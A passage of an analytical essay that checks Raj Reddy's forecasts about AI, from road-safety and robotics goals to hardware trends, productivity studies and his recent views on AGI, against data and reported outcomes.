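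On the broader reading of the goal, the whole country's death rate should have fallen by 80% to 90%. Mani found that deaths per 100 million miles fell by 51%, from 2.32 in 1988 to 1.13 in 2018. Deaths per 100,000 people fell by only 27%, from 15.4 to 11.2, because Americans drove more. Dividing the second rate by the first gives about 6,600 miles per person in 1988 and 9,900 in 2018. Mani attributed the decline partly to driver-assistance features and electronic stability control, but also to airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving, which have nothing to do with AI.

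Since then the rate has hardly changed, apart from a sharp rise and fall around the pandemic. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that there were 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is 53% below the 1988 rate. An 80% reduction would mean a rate of 0.46 and, with the same amount of driving, about 15,000 deaths a year. The latest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026. The rate for those months was 1.02, but it isn't comparable with the full-year figures, because the rate in the first half of 2025 was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

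A very effective technology can leave the national total almost unchanged if few cars have it. If it prevents a share *e* of deaths on the miles it covers, covers a share *c* of all miles, and every mile is equally risky, it prevents

*e* × *c*

of all deaths. With *e* = 85% and *c* = 1%, that comes to 0.85%, or about 310 of the deaths in 2025. To prevent 80% of all deaths, the same technology would have to cover 94% of miles.

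Waymo is a long way from even 1%. In an earlier safety update, the company said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. That is a little over 200 million miles a year, out of more than 3 trillion for the country, or about one mile in 15,000. On the assumptions above, it would save about two lives a year. But risk varies widely, and robotaxis don't operate on rural roads, where the death rate is considerably higher than in cities.

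Waymo opened its driverless robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than 1,200 of them around San Francisco (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

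In California alone, Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that nearly half the miles carried no passenger. Those miles count towards Waymo's safety record, but they don't replace anyone's driving. China has similar services, and the largest, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

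Driverless cars exist, and Reddy was right that machines could prevent most serious accidents. But the cheap device he described does not exist 38 years later, and at least part of the fall in the national death rate came from airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving.

### Learning to assemble, making factories, repairing spacecraft

Reddy's other physical goals lack a measure as convenient as accident rates. One goal, which was part of the challenge on self-organizing systems along with the textbook test, was for a machine to watch a person assemble an appliance and then do the job itself.

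A machine that learns assembly from video of a person has to recognize the parts, work out which movements matter, and reproduce their effect with a body of a different shape. Video also gives it little information about force, such as how hard to push a plug into a socket. In the early 1990s Katsushi Ikeuchi, at Reddy's Robotics Institute, built a system that watched a person put simple blocks together and derived an assembly plan for a robot. In 2018 two robot arms in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about twenty minutes, but researchers had programmed the steps by hand.

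Most of today's robots learn differently. A person steers the robot's arms through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements, much as ALVINN learned to steer. When Google released a compact version of its Gemini Robotics model in June 2025, it said 50 to 100 such demonstrations were enough for a new task. Learning by watching people use their own hands is less advanced. In February 2026 NVIDIA researchers reported training a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. This training greatly improved a robot hand's success at delicate tasks, but the researchers still used some demonstrations on the robot.

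Factory work shows the gap between demonstrations and routine use. Industrial robots have welded and assembled products for decades, following programs that engineers write for each job. Humanoid robots, which are supposed to be more flexible, have started with simpler work. In 2025 the company Figure's robots repeated one task at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said its Atlas humanoids would start sorting parts in its factories in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. Companies that sell robots have an incentive to be optimistic about such dates. Reddy's task, building a whole appliance after only watching someone build one, is harder than any of these.

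The goal of self-replicating systems was more ambitious still. Reddy imagined sending a small set of machine tools into space, where they would make 95% of a factory's parts from local materials. The attraction is in the arithmetic. If the tools can make a share *f* of the factory by weight, each ton sent from Earth yields

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

tons of factory. At 50% that is two tons, at 90% ten, and at 95% twenty. The last few percent are therefore worth the most, but they are also the hardest to make, because they include things like computer chips and precision bearings.

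By 2008, RepRap, a 3D printer designed at the University of Bath to copy itself, could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People had to buy the motors and electronics, supply the plastic and assemble the machine. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, sometimes for weeks without supervision, but it relies on a large network of suppliers for parts and materials. Neither system comes close to reproducing 95% of itself from local materials.

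Space adds the problem of finding the materials. Mani's only example was a NASA competition in which teams wrote software for virtual robots to find and extract resources on a simulated Moon. Real experiments have been small. Between 2021 and 2023, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, and in 2023 Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells on Earth from imitation lunar soil. Astronauts have printed tools and metal parts on the International Space Station with material brought from Earth. These experiments are still very far from a factory, and Reddy still had "Self-Reproducing Machinery and Robots" on his unfinished agenda in 2019.

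The same agenda listed "Remote Repair in Space" without defining it. Under a generous definition, engineers had already done it. In 2007 DARPA's Orbital Express mission transferred fuel and replaced a battery between two satellites designed for the purpose. In 2011 controllers on the ground used the robot Dextre to replace a faulty power unit on the space station. But most satellites have no parts that a robot can easily grip or swap. NASA planned a spacecraft to refuel one of these, the Earth-observation satellite Landsat 7, but announced in 2024 that it was cancelling the project after years of delays and rising costs. Northrop Grumman's two commercial service vehicles docked with ageing communications satellites in 2020 and 2021 and took over their steering, but did not repair them.

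In 1997 Reddy gave the bolder example of repairing a robot that had fallen over on Mars. He presented it as a kind of teleportation, with a person on Earth doing the work remotely. But a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel each way, so nobody on Earth could guide a mechanical hand there in real time, and the repair robot would have to do most of the job by itself.

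## Computer power, personal assistants and human-level AI

Reddy forecast computer hardware much as he forecast chess, by extending a measured trend. In the 1988 address, he thought everyone could have access by 2000 to a supercomputer costing under $1,000 that ran a personal assistant able to see and speak.

Reddy was roughly right about the hardware. A leading supercomputer of 1988, the Cray Y-MP, had up to eight processors and cost millions of dollars. A $1,000 PC of 2000 could do simple arithmetic faster than one of those processors, though not faster than all eight together. His word "everyone" was too strong, since only about half of American households owned a computer in 2000.

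The assistant came about 24 years late. In December 2024, OpenAI let ChatGPT users talk to the chatbot about what their phone's camera was showing, but the computing happened in data centres. A cheap device could do some of this by itself from 2025, when Google released Gemma 3n, a model that accepts pictures and sound and is small enough to run on a phone.

### A thousandfold every fifteen years

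In March 1997 Reddy forecast more exactly that a "giga-PC" would be available by 2000 for under $2,000, with a billion operations a second, a billion bits of memory and a network connection of a billion bits a second. A "tera-PC", a thousand times better on all three measures, would follow by 2015, and a "peta-PC", a thousand times better again, by 2030. That November, Reddy repeated the forecast in *The future of computing technology* (1997), but with the tera-PC and peta-PC arriving "before" 2015 and 2030.

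Reddy's forecasts for processors have held up best. AMD and Intel both began selling chips that ran at a billion cycles a second in March 2000, and PCs containing them cost less than $2,000 by the end of the year. If graphics chips count, the trillion mark was reached seven years early, in 2008, by AMD's Radeon HD 4850, a $199 graphics card that does many simple calculations at once. Whether the 2030 forecast has already been met depends on what counts as an operation. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5070 Ti, a $749 card from 2025, at about 1,400 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for very short, 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many of the operations. On ordinary 32-bit numbers, the card performs about 44 trillion operations a second.

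Memory kept up at first, as 128 megabytes, or about a billion bits, was common in 2000. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, and a typical PC of 2015 had 8 or 16. Reddy's own figures should have made him more careful here. He said that processors and memory were doubling "every twenty-four months or less", but a thousandfold improvement in fifteen years requires a doubling every eighteen months. If a quantity doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

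2^(*t*/*d*).

With *t* = 15 and *d* = 2, that is about 181, which would have meant 23 gigabytes in 2015, fairly close to what people had. He made an exception in case someone created a cartel, and memory makers did fix prices between 1999 and 2002. But the cartel ended long before 2015, so it can't explain much of the shortfall.

The forecast for network speed was the furthest off. In July 2000 Apple began selling a $1,599 Power Mac with a gigabit network socket, so the forecast billion bits per second was just about available on time. But most people with home internet access used modems some 20,000 times slower. In 2015 the usual socket was still one gigabit, a thousandth of the forecast speed.

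### Disks, and the danger of a short doubling time

Reddy made two forecasts about disk prices, three and a half years apart. In 1997 four gigabytes cost just under $400, and he expected $400 to buy four terabytes by 2010. In October 2000, when $100 bought 30 gigabytes, he gave a talk published as *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (2001). He forecast that $100 would buy 30 terabytes by 2010 and 30 petabytes, or 30,000 terabytes, by 2020. This lowered his expected 2010 price for a terabyte from $100 to about $3.

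In 2010 a two-terabyte disk cost roughly $100. The 1997 forecast was therefore too cautious by a factor of about two, and the 2000 forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about fifteen.

The main difference was the doubling time, which he had shortened from eighteen months to twelve. Over twenty years it matters enormously:

| Doubling time | Growth in 20 years | What $100 would buy in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
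| 12 months | 1,048,576 times | 31 petabytes |
| 18 months | about 10,300 times | 310 terabytes |
| 24 months | 1,024 times | 31 terabytes |
| about 32 months (actual) | about 170 times | 5 terabytes |

The last row relies on prices from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk. It paid about 11 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, so the price halved only about every four and a half years. That implies a price of about 2 cents in 2020, or five terabytes for $100. Reddy's forecast for 2020 was about 6,000 times too high.

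Reddy measured the trend in disk storage in the late 1990s, when new read heads let manufacturers increase the density of data on disks much faster than before or since. Progress slowed as the magnetic spots that hold each bit became so small that heat could flip them. Berliner's chess ratings also came from a period of fast progress, but Reddy extrapolated the trend in them by only ten years.

In his 2000 talk, Reddy described an even faster trend, with fibre-optic bandwidth doubling every eight months. He expected petabytes per second to cost "pennies per day" within ten to twenty years. A gigabit home connection, about eight million times slower, still costs a dollar or more a day in most of the United States.

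In 1997 he also thought that by 2025 a disk costing $100 or less could hold a record of everything a person ever did, which he put at under a petabyte. That size is reasonable, since eighty years of waking life is about 470,000 hours, and compressed video at one gigabyte an hour would fill 470 terabytes. But a petabyte of disks cost more than $10,000 in 2025. A record of only what a person said takes up far less space, and a disk big enough for that did cost under $100.

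### Why he did not expect a robot nation

In the October 2000 talk, Reddy argued against the most dramatic forecasts of the time. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned that spring that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could threaten humanity's survival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Reddy's colleague Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake people within decades. Reddy said that neither Joy's "dire consequences" nor the "robot nation" of Kurzweil and Moravec would come to pass. He was never pessimistic about AI, however. He called his 1995 Turing Award lecture *To Dream the Possible Dream*, after the song "The Impossible Dream" from the musical *Man of La Mancha*.

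He did not say that they were wrong about the technology. His argument was about money and ideas:

1. Human-level AI needs billions of dollars over a long period, as well as conceptual breakthroughs. He quoted John McCarthy's estimate from 1978 of "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects".
2. Society won't provide the money. Congress had just added $2.3 billion to the budget for health research and only $125 million for information technology, and venture capitalists wanted products they could sell soon.
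3. The breakthroughs had not happened either.
4. So the robot nation will not come.

The claim about money turned out to be badly wrong. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, so McCarthy's 0.3 comes to roughly $10 billion. OpenAI alone now spends about twice that in three months. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres and equipment for AI. Reddy was right that investors wanted something to sell, but he didn't foresee that general-purpose AI would itself become the product.

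The claim about breakthroughs was true in 2000, but it is also outdated now. Neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data do much of what researchers once tried to program by hand. Reddy had seen this work up close because Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, was at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. In an interview Hansen Hsu conducted for the Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Raj Reddy, Part 2 of 2* (2021), Reddy recalled that he had respected Hinton but was not sure the approach would work. By 2021, he believed that all future AI systems would be "learned rather than programmed".

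Reddy's conclusion still holds, in that there is no nation of robots in December 2026, but his argument no longer supports it. He had said that nobody would pay for human-level AI, so it would not come, and companies are now paying for it. That doesn't prove Kurzweil and Moravec right, since money may be necessary but not sufficient.

### A month's work in a day

Reddy's alternative to the robot nation was a group of people with "super human capabilities". Each would have thousands of software agents, some carried on the body and some on the network, and could do a month's work in a day. These people would form a "techno-elite" and mostly deal with one another. He expected them to live peacefully beside everyone else, except in rare conflicts, which he compared to those between Native Americans and settlers: "it will be an uneven contest!" The comparison is alarming in a talk meant to calm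 fears about technology. So far, no such group has formed because the agents have spread too widely. More than a billion people use AI, though the companies that own the best systems have a great deal of power.

Doing a month's work in a day is a speed-up of about 21 times, since a month has about 21 working days. In the same talk, Reddy also spoke of people who think and act 1,000 times faster than others. By 2019 he had settled on doing a day's work in an hour, a speed-up of eight times.

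Studies from 2026 found much smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed did double, and the share later undone didn't rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, a factor of 2.8, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, a factor of about 1.2 in a 40-hour week. This is their own estimate, and people aren't always good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

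Why are these numbers so far below eight, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more? Most jobs include things that the agent doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if the agent's part takes no time, it has to cover 87.5% of the job to make the whole job eight times faster, and more than 95% to make it 21 times faster. The software figures fit this pattern if they are treated as speeds. A 2.8-fold gain in coding would produce a 1.3-fold gain in releases if coding were about 36% of the work and testing, reviewing and deciding what to build were the rest.

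Reddy also had a theory of how the agents would work. He thought they would rely mostly on recognition, made possible by nearly unlimited memory, rather than on reasoning. His best example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who heard that a taxi had the number 1729 and immediately replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways:

1729 = 10³ + 9³ = 12³ + 1³.

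Reddy supposed that Ramanujan had worked this out earlier and remembered it. He also cited an experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon in which chess masters could rebuild a position from memory because they recognized familiar patterns, but amateurs could not. An agent would do the same with terabytes of stored knowledge. It would also question other people's agents, for free or for a fee, over networks like Napster, the music-sharing service.

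Today's agents fit this description only in part. A language model learns an enormous number of patterns from text and can search the web for facts it lacks. But it doesn't keep a copy of everything it has read, and its knowledge is usually stored in a company's data centre, not on a device the user wears or keeps on a desk. Reasoning has also mattered more than Reddy expected. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have improved results by having models reason at length before answering, and the AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 would be hard to explain by recognition alone.

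### Cognition amplifiers and guardian angels

From 2017 Reddy divided helpful agents into cognition amplifiers and guardian angels. He explained the two kinds in *An interview with Dr. Raj Reddy on artificial intelligence* (2018), by the editorial staff of the Chinese engineering journal FITEE. A cognition amplifier does what its user knows how to do but finds boring, like a chauffeur driving for someone who has a licence. A guardian angel does what the user can't, such as warn of an accident or an earthquake. In 2019 he added that both should be always on and always learning, and that an amplifier should anticipate what its user wants. Gulf Times' *Artificial intelligence in focus at CMU Q lecture* reports that he saw amplifiers as the short-term opportunity and guardian angels as the long-term one.

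Amplifiers exist under a loose definition. Coding agents do work that programmers know how to do, only faster. However, most of them wait for instructions, and most models don't keep learning from each user as Reddy wanted. They store notes about earlier conversations, which is a more limited kind of memory.

His main example for guardian angels was the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He told Hansen Hsu that an ideal system would have warned each fisherman on the south Indian coast, in a few plain words of Tamil, in time to run. It would need to know where everyone was and what language they spoke without destroying their privacy. He suggested grouping people by what they had in common, so that a separate system could alert the whole group. He thought this required an AI with "god-like properties", and that it might take five, ten or fifty years.

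Much of it needs no such AI. A mobile network can send a message to every phone within range of a mast without knowing who is there, which avoids most of the privacy problem. The 2004 tsunami took about two hours to reach India, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system. Governments have since built one. Since 2020, Google has used the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and warn people farther away. But Google later admitted that when a huge earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, its system sent its most urgent warning to only 469 people, when about ten million could have received it. These warnings also come only seconds ahead, after the earthquake has started, whereas Reddy's example was knowing a day ahead that one would happen.

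In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Pioneer With Provocative Plans for Humanity* (2024), Reddy proposes that governments require everyone to wear a smartwatch that monitors their health. During a pandemic, only people with a "clean passport" on the watch could board a bus or plane. He compared this to a driver's licence. He also said that people would share their data only by opting in, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory watch. He said he didn't know when this would happen.

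### His views since 2020

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Reddy dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. "Nobody is working on AGI," he told Hansen Hsu. This was wrong, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made it their stated aim. Reddy mainly objected that nobody had defined success, whereas anyone can see whether a chess program wins. He preferred a list from Allen Newell: an intelligent system should learn from experience, use a great deal of knowledge, work in real time, cope with error and ambiguity, use symbols and abstractions, and communicate in language. He said that no system could do all of these, and that most people don't have general intelligence either.

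In the same interview, he acknowledged that reading a chapter and answering the questions was still unsolved, which corrects the impression he gave in 2019. He had once thought that recognizing unrehearsed speech from the general public would not happen in his lifetime, although in 1988 he had expected a satisfactory solution within a decade. He recalled betting the computer scientist John Hennessy that people would be able to get a self-driving car in about ten years, a bet he lost in 2005. He said most of his bets come true eventually, "whether it is two years later or ten years later". His forecast about programming was better. He argued that there would never be enough programmers and that computers would have to write their own programs, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

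Reddy's boldest recent forecast is that AI will raise the world's annual output from about $100 trillion to over $1,000 trillion by 2040. It appears in the abstract of a lecture in Hong Kong, HKUST's *The Promise and Perils of AI*, and the starting figure suggests that he wrote it after 2021. He was probably reasoning as he did in Quanta Magazine, where he said that if everyone can do a day's work in an hour, they can do ten times as much, and the world will be ten times richer.

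World output in 2026 is about $120 trillion, so it would have to grow by about 16% a year until 2040 to meet Reddy's forecast. It has recently grown by about 3% a year after inflation, and even China grew by only about 10% a year in its best decades. Reddy also expects AI to make goods far cheaper, and if prices fell to a tenth, people would have to buy a hundred times as much for total spending to rise tenfold. He doesn't say whether he means spending or output adjusted for prices, but the world is not on course for either.

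In the Hong Kong abstract, Reddy dismisses the risk of runaway AI that enslaves or exterminates people. He blames "media hysteria" for the fear and compares the danger to an asteroid hitting the Earth. He writes that a new species of "transhuman and post-human" is "thousands of years away ...". That estimate is for a successor species, not for AGI, and he gives no argument for it in the abstract. It fits poorly with his 2000 talk, in which he accepted that Moravec and Kurzweil might be right if someone paid for the research.

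He takes some other dangers more seriously. He wants a treaty on autonomous weapons modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and "humane" AI weapons that disable an enemy instead of killing. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments at a UN conference in November 2026 agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding. Reddy told Quanta Magazine that governments should guarantee workers who lose their jobs to AI their old pay for ten years, then let it fall gradually to half. He called AI's heavy use of electricity "temporary" because governments could cap it and force companies to be more efficient, but so far it has kept growing.

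He has also warned that AI makes mistakes. IIIT Hyderabad's *Einstein in Your Pocket* describes a talk in which he told teachers that they could already cut their lectures by half, and that every student would soon carry a personal AI. He said students would still need to learn enough to check the answers, because the models "hallucinate", or make things up.

By 2026 Reddy seems to have changed his mind about AGI. The keynote abstract for the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *National Robotics Week Robotics Institute Open House*, apparently from that April, refers to AGI's "potential arrival". He anticipates assistants and humanoid robots that do most skilled work at 10% of today's cost, while people supervise them and train robots in new skills. In what he calls the "Maharaja Model", machines would serve people so well that work becomes optional. He gives no dates for these forecasts.
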